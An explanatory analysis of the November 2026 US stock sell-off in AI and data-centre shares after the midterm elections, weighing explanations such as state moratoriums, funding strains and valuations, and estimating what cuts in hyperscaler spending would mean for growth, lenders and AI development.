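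The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, rose 3% the day after the election, its best performance after a midterm in 44 years, according to *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026). The price of oil fell by over 8%, and Gioino suggests that investors expected steadier policy from a divided government. But shares in companies that supply data centres were already falling. Nvidia lost 3%, the power producer Vistra 14%, and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, 13%.

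South Korea's main index then fell 5.3% overnight. Trading in New York was mixed at first on 5 November, as chipmakers fell and companies that had reported strong profits rose, according to Newsday's *AI stocks keep falling, as oil prices and bond yields steady* (2026). Four of the S&P 500's 11 sectors were still up in the afternoon. By the close all 11 were down, according to KSL's *Massive tech sell-off wipes $2.5 trillion from the stock market*, and the Nasdaq 100 had fallen 6.4%, its worst day since March 2020.

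The Composite closed nearly 12% below its record. It fell only about 4.2% over the two days after the election, because a gain on the first day offset part of the crash on the second. Roughly two-thirds of the decline therefore happened before any votes were counted. Doubts about returns account for only part of that earlier decline, since investors were also worried about oil prices and interest rates, and some may have sold in October because they expected the Democrats to win.

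### Why some reports say $3 trillion

The $2.5 trillion figure is Reuters' estimate of the market value that Nasdaq 100 companies had lost by the close on 5 November (Sunny K S, 2026, *$2.5 Trillion Wiped Off the Nasdaq 100*). The $3 trillion in Gioino's headline covers all American shares and dates from the afternoon, when the S&P 500 was down 3.8%. The index closed down 4.4%, so the whole market's final loss was probably closer to $3.5 trillion. By the same calculation, the previous day's rally had added about $1.3 trillion, and few headlines gave the loss net of that gain.

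KSL reports the $2.5 trillion as the Nasdaq Composite's loss, and that index also includes thousands of smaller companies. Both versions can be nearly right because the companies in the Nasdaq 100 make up most of the Composite's value.

These figures are drops in market value, not money that the companies spent or had to repay. If a company has a billion shares and the price drops by $10, its market value falls by $10 billion, but it has as much cash as before. The drop affects its cash only if it later has to sell new shares at the lower price or pay more to borrow.

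### What the election changed for data centres

Democrats won both chambers of Congress, but the state results mattered most for data centres. O'Rourke told Reuters that the lasting theme would be a slower build-out, especially because Democrats had won many governorships, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). State and local governments control much of what a data centre needs before construction can start, including environmental permits. Voters also passed most of the 41 ballot measures on slowing data centre construction, Gioino reports.

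Texas worried investors most. Google, Meta, Oracle and OpenAI are all investing heavily in data centres there, and Gina Hinojosa won the governorship after campaigning for a temporary halt to new ones. She also wants to end some of the builders' tax breaks. But the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had already told the state's environmental agency to pause permits during a review, according to Sunny K S. Permits would therefore not have continued as normal even if the Republicans had won, but the election changed who would decide when the pause ends and on what conditions.

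Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk around 30% of the US data centre capacity due to open in 2028. Pauses mainly affect projects that don't yet have permits. Companies can keep building approved projects, which probably include most of those due to open in 2027. "At risk" covers anything from a few months' delay to cancellation.

A chipmaker's value depends heavily on how long the restrictions last. Suppose its market value is 25 times its annual profit, and half of that profit comes from American data centres. If it loses 30% of this business for one year and then recovers, it loses 15% of a year's profit, or 0.6% of its market value. A permanent loss of the same size would reduce its value by 15%. Profit usually falls faster than sales, but even if the one-year loss were twice as large, it would be only 1.2% of market value.

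Chipmakers' shares fell by 12.3% on 5 November. UBS's estimate could justify a fall that large only if investors expected that the restrictions would last many years and that technology companies would not build elsewhere. If investors expected a pause of a year or two, either something else caused most of the fall or they overreacted. Keith Lerner of Truist Advisory Services thought the week's moves looked more like a knee-jerk reaction than a guide to how technology shares would do under a Democratic Congress, according to a CNN report republished by KSL.

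### Testing the explanations against the shares that fell

Investors and journalists offered four main explanations for the crash, and each predicts different losers.

| Explanation | Shares that should fall most |
|---|---|
| The spending will earn too little | Hyperscalers, and their suppliers if investors expect spending cuts |
| Funding is running short | Neoclouds and other heavy borrowers, and the chipmakers that sell to them |
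| Shares were too expensive | Shares priced for many years of fast growth |
| Politicians will slow building | Chipmakers, power suppliers and developers of unfinished data centres |

Comparing 5 November with the two large falls before the election helps, because the same companies faced different news:

| | 22 October | 30 October | 5 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | −2.6% | −2.9% | −5.5% |
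| Amazon | −4.6% | −1.4% | −2.2% |
| Alphabet | −3.1% | −1.4% | −2.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.2% | −1.6% | −3.6% |
| Nvidia | −4.4% | −4.2% | −9.3% |
| AMD | −8.1% | −10.9% | −17% |

On 22 October, when Meta's cash flow was the main news, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft fell by an average of 3.3%, more than the Composite. On 5 November they fell by an average of 2.7%, about half as much as the Composite. If investors had mainly feared that the hyperscalers were wasting money, the hyperscalers' shares should have fallen more than the market, as they did on 22 October.

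Alphabet's losses support the same conclusion. The company lost $482 billion of market value on 29 October, the day after its results, and only about $75 billion on 5 November. Investors had already lowered their valuation of Alphabet when they learned about its cash flow and search business, and they learned nothing new about either from the election.

The fall on 30 October complicates this argument. The hyperscalers also fell about half as much as the Composite that day, before there were any election results to explain it. When chipmakers lead a fall, investors probably expect fewer chip sales, but the prices don't show why. Hyperscalers could buy fewer chips because they doubt their returns or because they can't get permits.

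The best evidence that the election mattered comes from 4 November, when Vistra and Vertiv each lost more than an eighth of their value while the Dow rose 3%. Gioino attributes the two falls to fear of data centre moratoriums, and the timing supports this, because the votes had been counted overnight. Doubts about returns were already weeks old and gave investors no particular reason to sell a power producer that morning.

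### Was it really about funding?

Fears about funding would produce much of the pattern seen on 5 November. Neoclouds buy chips with borrowed money, so chipmakers lose sales when lenders pull back. Hyperscalers can still pay for much of what they buy from their own cash. In October, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said neoclouds had very strong demand but a lack of capital was limiting their growth, according to 楚楚.

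On 5 November the neocloud Nebius fell 15%, and the data centre operators Applied Digital, Cipher Digital and IREN each fell more than 14%. The annual cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt reached a record 12.7% of the insured amount. A shortage of funding could explain these moves, but so could a slowdown in building, since these companies have many unfinished projects.

CoreWeave's shares are more useful for distinguishing the two. If investors were mainly worried about lenders, CoreWeave should have fallen more than AMD, which doesn't depend on borrowing to build data centres. That happened on 22 October, when CoreWeave fell 10.1% and AMD 8.1%. On 5 November CoreWeave fell about 10% again, but AMD fell 17%. A moratorium could produce this result, because it would make CoreWeave's finished data centres scarcer and more valuable even as it delayed the others. AMD would get no similar benefit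 if customers couldn't install its chips.

This comparison isn't conclusive. CoreWeave had already fallen sharply on 4 November. AMD was due to report results on election night, so some of AMD's fall may have been a delayed reaction to those results.

Interest rates also fell, which does not fit a pure funding scare. The yield on ten-year US government bonds, which influences borrowing costs across the economy, dropped to 4.84% on 5 November, its lowest in two months, as investors bought the bonds for safety. Risky borrowers can still face higher costs when yields fall if lenders demand a larger risk premium, as the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt suggests they did. Higher interest rates can help explain why neoclouds were vulnerable, but they did not set off this fall in stocks.

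Permits and funding are hard to separate. A neocloud that waits a year for a permit may owe interest without collecting any rent. A lender that reads about a moratorium in Texas has good reason to charge more for a loan to build there. The election could therefore have caused the funding fears on 5 November, even though investors had worried about funding since the summer.

### How much did high prices add?

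High valuations explain the size of a fall better than its timing. Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year and expect a company's profit to grow 6% a year indefinitely. Its shares are then worth 25 times next year's profit. If investors lower their growth forecast to 5.5%, the shares are worth about 22 times next year's profit, or 11% less. If they had expected growth of 2% a year, the same half-point cut would have lowered the share price by only 6%.

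A small change in investors' expectations for AI can therefore cause a large fall in the shares of a fast-growing chipmaker. Ted Parkhill of Incline Investment Management told Reuters that the market was moving "from the promise of AI to the price of AI". On this view, investors may sell even if they still expect AI to be very useful, because the shares already cost as much as that success would justify.

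A simpler version of the explanation is that the shares that had risen most fell the most. The evidence is mixed. South Korea's main index had risen more than 20% in 2026 before its fall, but Nvidia's 9.3% drop erased its whole gain for the year, so it can't have been up by much more than 10%. CoreWeave was already far below its June 2025 peak before the crash, and by the end of 5 November it was down 76% from that peak.

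### Why a ban on building can help the builder

Amazon, Meta and Alphabet shares rose on 4 November. KSL reports that investors thought new restrictions would free up cash that would otherwise go into data centres. The election caused the rise, but if KSL's explanation is right, the rise is also evidence that investors doubted the returns on data centres.

For example, a company might plan to spend $100 billion on data centres. If investors think the data centres will be worth only $80 billion, a government ban on the plan would raise the company's value by the $20 billion they expected it to lose. A ban would lower the company's value by $20 billion if they think the data centres will be worth $120 billion. Shareholders should therefore welcome a ban only if they think the spending will earn too little.

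If the hyperscalers are building partly to keep customers from one another, their shareholders could welcome a ban that also stops competitors, even if they wouldn't want their own company to stop alone. Ed Yardeni, who runs a research firm, took a similar view of the market as a whole. He thought the build-out had become too speculative and told CNN, in the report that KSL republished, "We want a slowdown in the AI buildout."

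The evidence from 4 November is weaker than it looks because the whole market rose that day, with the S&P 500 up 1.6%, and cheaper oil is good for most companies. Only a gain well beyond the market's would suggest that investors were pleased about lower spending in particular. Hyperscaler shares fell with the market the next day, and KSL thought investors had probably decided that restrictions would hurt these companies after all. But Amazon and Alphabet fell half as much as the S&P 500, so the crash doesn't show that investors had completely changed their minds. They may have sold these shares along with everything else.

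### What one day's prices cannot show

A share price reflects the decisions of everyone who traded that day, most of whom never explain why they bought or sold. News explanations come mainly from strategists whom journalists called while prices were moving. By early afternoon on 5 November, CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* (2026) was already linking the fall to the election, a reasonable explanation that nobody had yet had time to test.

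The day's delay is a problem for the election explanation, because investors knew the main results before trading began on 4 November and prices usually react to public news within minutes. More selling may have come a day later because the falls in Asia alarmed American investors and some who had borrowed to buy shares had to sell as prices dropped. Or investors may have needed a day to turn their attention from Congress to Texas.

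The $2.5 trillion is too high as an estimate of the cost of data centre politics, because other news that arrived in between also affected companies that people count as part of the AI trade. Qualcomm, which makes chips for phones, missed forecasts on the evening of 4 November and fell 9.5% the next day. It blamed the cost of memory, which has little to do with building permits. Tesla fell 11% and SpaceX 9%, and the Democratic victories had raised questions about a possible merger of the two companies. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was checking some of its neocloud suppliers more closely.

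We also can't use prices to divide a fall between causes that depend on each other. A neocloud might survive either a year's delay or a shortage of cash, but the two together could bankrupt it. If investors sell because they now expect both, it makes no sense to say that 60% of the fall came from one problem and 40% from the other. Similarly, the election might have caused a fall of only 1% or 2% if investors had been confident about returns. Doubts in October could therefore have made the crash larger even if they didn't set it off.

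The fall doesn't show that investors were right, since shares could just as easily be too cheap after the crash as too expensive before it. Around midday, Turnquist told Reuters that volatility had not yet reached the extremes historically seen when panicked investors give up and prices turn. The VIX, an index of how much investors expect share prices to swing, jumped about 70% that day, but only to its highest level in seven months.

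### From the crash to early December

A month later the Composite was about where the crash had left it, after a recovery, a second slide and another recovery.

| Date | Nasdaq Composite | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November | roughly 24,300 (estimate) | about 7,350 |
| 13 November | 25,136 | 7,562 |
| 19 November | 23,879 | 7,176 |
| 1 December | 24,800 | 7,404 |
| 4 December | 24,186 | 7,297 |

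By 13 November the S&P 500 had regained more than 60% of what it lost on the day of the crash. If investors had thought on 5 November that new state governments would permanently limit data centres, many of them had evidently become less sure within a week, even though no governor had yet taken office or lifted a pause.

The Composite fell 5% over the next four trading days, to below its level after the crash. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026) attributed the losses on 19 November to worries that the AI boom might be over. But the Dow, which has fewer technology companies, fell 6.2% over the same four days, and more than 90% of the companies in the S&P 500 fell on the 19th. When technology shares fell on 22 October, most shares had risen. Something broader than AI probably also pushed shares down in mid-November. Investors were keen to buy Anthropic's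 shares when they began trading on the 19th, even as the market dropped.

Nvidia's share price became a less reliable measure of opinion about AI during these weeks because it was also reacting to news about its chief executive's position. Huang resigned in November, and the board reinstated him on the 23rd, less than two weeks later. In early December he faced questions in Congress after some of Nvidia's most advanced chips ended up in China. Nvidia fell more than 3% on 2 December after lawmakers said his explanations had not convinced them, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). Jed Ellerbroek of Argent Capital said investors had given Huang "a pass" but were struggling to judge how much the anger in Congress mattered. A threat of stricter export controls would lower Nvidia's value even if every American data centre were highly profitable.

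Other AI shares had been recovering. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026) reports that the selling had eased by 25 November. On 1 December, AMD rose 8.4% after Waymo chose its processors for robotaxis. The analyst Luke Lango took the recovery as a sign that sellers were "running out of ammunition", according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026).

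On 4 December investors got news of a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. That was nearly 20% below the company's target, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026), and roughly the same as two months earlier. The report bore directly on returns because OpenAI's suppliers are counting on that revenue to grow. Lango called it "arguably the worst news we've seen since the sell-off started".

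CoreWeave fell 12.2% that day and Oracle, which has a $300 billion contract with OpenAI, fell 9.5%, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks*. AMD fell 8.0%. Nvidia fell 7.8%, but it had also delayed filing its quarterly accounts. CoreWeave fell more than AMD, as it had on 22 October, whereas AMD fell more in the crash. Anthropic rose 4.1%, which suggests that investors had not given up on AI altogether but thought some customers were moving from OpenAI to a rival.

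The selling was also much narrower than on 5 November. More companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell, according to Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026), though a weak jobs report also affected prices by making a large increase in interest rates less likely. The Composite lost 2.4%, close to its 2.6% fall after Meta's results. News about returns and funding dominated both days, and the index fell less than half as much as in the crash. The comparison is rough because the news on those days may have been less serious, but it suggests that doubts about returns would not have caused a 5.5% fall without the election.

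## What would happen if the companies cut their spending?

If Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta cut their spending, their cash flow would improve almost immediately and their suppliers would lose sales. Most economists who have estimated the effect expect slower US growth, not a recession, partly because American companies import most of the equipment. A fall in share prices could easily do more damage than the spending cut.

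In October the companies were planning to spend more in 2027. But Vicky Redwood of the forecasting firm Capital Economics expects AI investment to grow more slowly that year and then fall by about 10% in 2028 (Ma, 2026, *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*).

### A cut or slower growth?

Chipmakers' sales depend on how much the companies spend each year. Growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, depends on how much that spending changes, so spending that stays at a record level adds nothing to growth. The companies' computing power depends on what they have bought over several years, so it can keep rising after a cut.

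If the four companies meet their 2026 plans, they will have spent about $1.4 trillion in three years. The table shows what different levels of spending in 2027 would mean:

| Spending in 2027 | Change in suppliers' sales to the four | Direct effect on US GDP | Spending as a share of the previous three years' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | +37% | +0.2% | 71% |
| $730bn (no change) | 0% | 0% | 52% |
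| $657bn (10% cut) | −10% | −0.05% | 47% |
| $365bn (50% cut) | −50% | −0.3% | 26% |

The GDP column assumes that all the spending is in the United States and that 75% of it goes to imports, the share the economist Jason Furman uses in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026).

Flat spending would seriously disappoint investors who expected a chipmaker's sales to grow by a third, even though the companies would still be adding a great deal of computing. Slower spending growth could also make a later cut less likely. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) quotes a Wall Street veteran who considers limits on spending "healthy for the durability of the AI boom".

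### The companies and their suppliers

At third-quarter rates, Meta could have brought its free cash flow back to zero by cutting capex 6%, and Alphabet by cutting it 18%. Over the past twelve months, Amazon would have needed a 20% cut. The companies' purchase commitments limit how quickly they could cut spending. Profit would recover more slowly than cash, because depreciation on equipment they already own would continue for years. They would also lose future sales if customers were still waiting for capacity.

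A cut would probably reduce chipmakers' sales first, because companies order chips later than buildings. Suppose a company spends 35% of its budget on buildings it can't easily stop and 65% on servers and networking equipment. To cut the total by 10%, it would have to cut equipment spending by about 15%.

Much of that loss would fall on Asia. Redwood expects slower AI investment to take about three percentage points off Taiwan's growth in 2027 and one point off South Korea's, even though she still expects the investment to rise that year.

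Builders would still finish many of the sites already under way, so their work would run out some time after the cuts. They have few other projects to turn to. Furman found that spending on American nonresidential construction other than data centres and power fell 13% over the past year, after adjusting for construction costs. Factory construction fell 22%.

Power suppliers would keep selling electricity to finished data centres but lose much of the growth they expect. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports that a 200-megawatt campus draws as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes. If a utility has built a substation for a campus that never opens, it may try to recover the cost from its other customers.

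### Lenders

A cut would make the hyperscalers safer borrowers because they would need less new debt. The danger for lenders would come from half-finished projects and from smaller companies that depend on hyperscalers as tenants.

According to Van Nieuwerburgh, debt funds 70–80% of the cost of many data centre buildings and their power equipment. The buildings and power equipment for a 200-megawatt campus cost about $2.6 billion, so lenders who provided 75% of that would be owed $1.95 billion. If the tenant left and the site sold for 40% less than it cost, the owners would lose their whole stake and the lenders would be about $390 million short.

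The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to companies involved in financing advanced computing, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). Any likely loss would be far smaller, because the total includes loans to big technology companies and utilities that could repay them even after a spending cut.

Technology companies would bear some of the losses themselves. Chipmakers often guarantee the resale value of chips that customers use as collateral, according to 第一财经's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), a summary of the Federal Reserve's November report on financial stability. The chipmakers would owe money on those guarantees just as their sales were falling. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that seven companies' leases, contracts and guarantees have grown faster than their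 debt.

In an October survey in Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* (2026), finance experts disagreed about whether such ties make the system safer. Jonathan Parker of MIT argued that when chip suppliers lend to their customers, more of the risk stays inside the industry and out of banks and pension funds. Darrell Duffie of Stanford thought the ties increase fragility. Parker may be right about loans from suppliers, but the Fed's exposure figure shows that banks are heavily involved in the rest of the financing.

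### Household wealth

People tend to spend less when their shares and pension funds lose value. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites an estimate that American consumption changes by about 2.7 cents a year for each dollar of share wealth gained or lost. At that rate, the $2.5 trillion fall in share values on 5 November would reduce annual spending by about $68 billion, or 0.2% of GDP, if prices didn't recover. That is about three-quarters of the direct effect of halving the four companies' capex. The true figure is probably lower, because foreigners own some of the shares.

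The effect may be growing. Mitra and Rapach (2026), in *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, found that consumption now responds more strongly to share prices than it used to. They modelled falls of 25%, 35% and 50% in the S&P 500 and projected historically large drops in consumption. Redwood expects a smaller fall, with the index ending 2027 about 17% below its October peak.

Households had become more cautious before the crash. Inflation-adjusted consumer spending stalled in October, and the saving rate rose from 3.6% to 4.1% (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*).

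### How much of US growth comes from AI?

The growth rate in Brown's headline is an annual rate, and the official statistics have no separate figure for AI. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) attributed the quarter's growth to investment, consumer spending and government spending. BEA first estimated growth at 3.4%. In that estimate, investment in computers and related equipment rose 37.4% and spending on software rose 9.6%, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026).

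Much of this investment doesn't raise GDP, because GDP counts only what a country produces. When an American company buys a $10,000 server from Taiwan, statisticians add $10,000 to investment and subtract $10,000 for imports, so GDP stays the same.

Three Federal Reserve economists estimated what was left after imports in Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. The AI figures below are theirs, as reported in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026):

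| Percentage points of annualized growth | Fourth quarter 2025 | First quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related investment | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Net imports of computers and parts | −0.61 | −0.45 |
| Net contribution of AI | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| Growth of the whole economy | 0.2 | 2.1 |

AI therefore accounted for about a third of growth in the first quarter, the same share that ING (2026) estimates for the whole year. Such shares can mislead when growth is weak. Van Nieuwerburgh wrote that AI infrastructure accounted for essentially all US growth in the last quarter of 2025. In the Fed economists' figures for that quarter, AI's contribution was more than three times total growth before subtracting imports. After subtracting them, the contribution was tiny but still about 70% of growth.

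Soto and colleagues count all software and power facilities, even those unrelated to AI, and leave out networking equipment. Furman counts only spending above its earlier trend and finds a smaller effect. That extra spending had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, but about one percentage point of it went to imports. Using the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy, he estimates that the build-out had raised GDP by about 0.3% since mid-2024, or 0.6% if the effect of the boom in share prices is included.

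The build-out has also pushed up interest rates and competed with other projects. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Home building shrank in the third quarter, which Rainey attributes to competition from data centres. If AI spending fell, some of that investment would probably recover.

### Could a cut cause a recession?

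Most of the estimates are too small to cause a recession in an economy that grew at a rate of 2.2% in the second quarter and 4.3% in the third:

| Source | What happens | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Furman | The build-out ends and AI shares lose their gains | Growth half a point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second |
| Redwood | AI investment keeps rising, but more slowly | Growth about 0.3 points lower |
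| Redwood | AI investment falls by 10% | GDP about 0.1% lower |
| Redwood | Share prices fall | GDP about 0.4% lower |
| Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) | Household wealth stops growing for a year | Growth about two-thirds of a point lower |
| The Economist | Shares fall as far as in the dot-com bust | Consumer spending lower by 1.6% of GDP |

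The Economist's estimate, republished in The Nightly's *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand could spark*, is the only one in the table that comes with a recession forecast. Shares would have to lose about $20 trillion, eight times the loss on 5 November, to reduce spending that much if households cut 2.7 cents of spending for each dollar of losses. The Economist's rule of thumb may use a higher figure.

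Caldwell (2026), in *Could an AI Spending Crunch Cause a Recession?*, also thinks a recession is unlikely, because the Federal Reserve should be able to offset the lost demand by cutting interest rates, though it might hesitate while inflation is at 3.8%. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) gives two further reasons: data centre projects take a long time, so spending would fall gradually, and technology companies have hired few people they would then lay off.

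The effects of a panic are harder to model. Econbrowser warns that a disorderly fall in markets would create uncertainty, which itself makes people and companies spend less. Aleksandar Tomic, the Boston College economist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a small problem at the tech companies would seriously hurt the rest of the market.

There was evidence for both sides in October and November. On 22 October most American shares rose while AI shares fell, but on 5 November every sector of the S&P 500 fell. Barclays strategists take a view close to Tomic's. They consider the economy's other supports "irrelevant" if the AI trade is unwinding, according to MarketWatch's *If the AI trade unwinds, other pillars holding up the U.S. economy* (2026). They don't seem to expect an unwinding, since their 2027 target for the S&P 500 is 8,700, about 19% above its level in early December.

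John Cochrane of Stanford is less worried. He said in the October survey that there was "a big bet going on", as there was on the internet in 1999, but that shocks hitting many industries at once, such as wars and financial crises, are more dangerous. His argument depends on the losses staying mostly within one industry, which Tomic doubts.

In July, CNN asked Microsoft's Satya Nadella whether AI was a bubble. He said its productivity gains had to produce growth across the whole economy, otherwise "we're not going to have this movie end well", according to The Next Web's *Nadella won’t call it a bubble*.

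Flat spending adds nothing to growth, so the growth Nadella wants has to come from people using AI. National statistics show little sign of it yet. Soto and colleagues found that industries more exposed to AI had faster productivity growth, but that the gap had been fairly steady over time. Redwood expects AI to raise American productivity by about 1% a year for several years. In an economy of roughly $34 trillion, that would add about $340 billion to annual output in the first year and about $1 trillion by the third.

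Growth on that scale would meet Nadella's condition, but it wouldn't guarantee the hyperscalers a profit, because competition could force them to pass on most of the gain to their customers. Conversely, Meta could earn a good return by taking advertising from television without making the economy any larger.

### Is this the telecom boom again?

In the late 1990s, telephone and internet companies laid huge amounts of fibre-optic cable for traffic that took years to arrive, and many of them went bankrupt.

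| | Telecom build-out | AI build-out |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 0.8% of GDP a year, 1996–2003 | About 2.8% a year, projected for 2025–2032 |
| Debt | Heavy, often owed by companies with weak earnings | About 40% of funding, projected for 2025–2028 |
| Capacity in use | 2.7% of fibre in 2002 | No comparable figure; cloud companies report shortages |
| Life of the assets | Decades for fibre | About three to six years for chips, 20 or more for buildings |

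Van Nieuwerburgh made the size estimates, and his AI projection assumes that builders complete 200 gigawatts of announced or planned American capacity, which they may not. But on Furman's narrower measure, the AI boom is already larger than the telecom boom was, at 1.3% of GDP above trend. It has also grown faster. Telecom companies' capital spending rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, while the four hyperscalers' spending has almost tripled in two years. If AI spending fell by the same proportion as telecom spending did, its suppliers would therefore lose more than telecom suppliers did, though many of them are now in Asia.

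The 40% debt figure is a Morgan Stanley estimate that Van Nieuwerburgh cites. The difference between the two booms is clearest in the largest companies. WorldCom owed about $41 billion when it went bankrupt in 2002, after inflating its profits. Meta has almost twice as much long-term debt, but its operations generate enough cash to equal that debt in under eight months.

That advantage is shrinking. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, January 2026) described a shift from cash flow to debt. According to the Fed report summarized by 第一财经, borrowing for advanced computing rose from less than 6% in 2023 to about 31% in 2026 as a share of bonds issued by financially strong companies outside finance.

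Suppliers also lent to their customers in both the telecom and AI booms. Campbell Harvey of Duke said in the October survey that Nvidia's lending is small compared with its cash flow, and that its finances are much stronger than those of Lucent, an equipment maker that financed its telecom customers. Neoclouds, which depend on borrowing, resemble the failed telecom companies more closely than hyperscalers do.

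The comparison with telecom companies is weakest on capacity, because most of their fibre was unused, whereas Microsoft and Amazon say they can't meet demand. Still, the 2.7% of fibre in use exaggerates how badly telecom companies misjudged traffic, because laying extra strands costs little once a trench is open and better equipment let each strand carry far more data. AI companies could also end up with unused capacity if models become much cheaper to run and use doesn't grow enough to make up for it.

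Chips lose their value faster than the cables that buyers of bankrupt telecom companies got, which stayed useful for decades. That would make a failed neocloud's assets worth less to a buyer each year, but it also means a glut of chips would disappear sooner. If chips last six years and a company's chips are evenly spread in age, a sixth of them wear out each year, so the company would have to start buying again fairly soon.

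### What a cut would mean for AI development

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt campus for training AI models costs $8.2 billion. About $2.2 billion of that is for the building, $0.4 billion for its power connection and $5.6 billion for the computing equipment. The equipment goes in last, often years after the company starts seeking power and permits.

How soon a cut affects computing power depends on what the companies cut. If they stop looking for new sites, they may notice little difference for two years or more, but if they stop buying chips, growth in computing power could slow within months and finished buildings would stand empty. The United States has about 50 gigawatts of data centre capacity and another 36 under construction. Equipping all 36 gigawatts for AI would cost about $1 trillion at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices.

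A smaller budget can still buy more computing than the year before, because each generation of chips does more computing per dollar. If the cost of computing falls by 25% in a year, a company that cuts its chip budget by 10% can still add 20% more computing than it added the previous year. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that official figures for computer spending understate real growth for this reason, while rising construction costs cause the figures for buildings to overstate it. A cut might also lower the price of memory chips, so the remaining money would buy more.

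If computing capacity stopped growing, an AI lab short of money would probably protect the work that customers pay for, so training and experiments could slow more than total computing power does.

How much AI progress would slow is uncertain, because better methods also improve models. Suppose a laboratory quadruples its computing power each year while its researchers make training three times as efficient. Together these give it the equivalent of 12 times as much computing. The table shows how long it would take to make the same advance if computing grew more slowly:

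| Computing power | Efficiency improves as before | Efficiency slows in proportion to computing growth |
|---|---|---|
| Quadruples each year | 12 months | 12 months |
| Doubles each year | 17 months | 24 months |
| Doesn't grow | 27 months | No further progress |

The middle column is right if better methods come mainly from researchers' ideas, and the last column is right if researchers need ever larger experiments to find them. Past trends don't easily show which is true. Soto and colleagues report that the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every several months, but computing power was also growing rapidly over that period.

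Redwood forecasts a 10% fall in spending in 2028. Computing power would probably still grow, since the fall would follow another year of higher spending. A deep cut in chip purchases could bring development much closer to the bottom row, though models already in training would still be released first.
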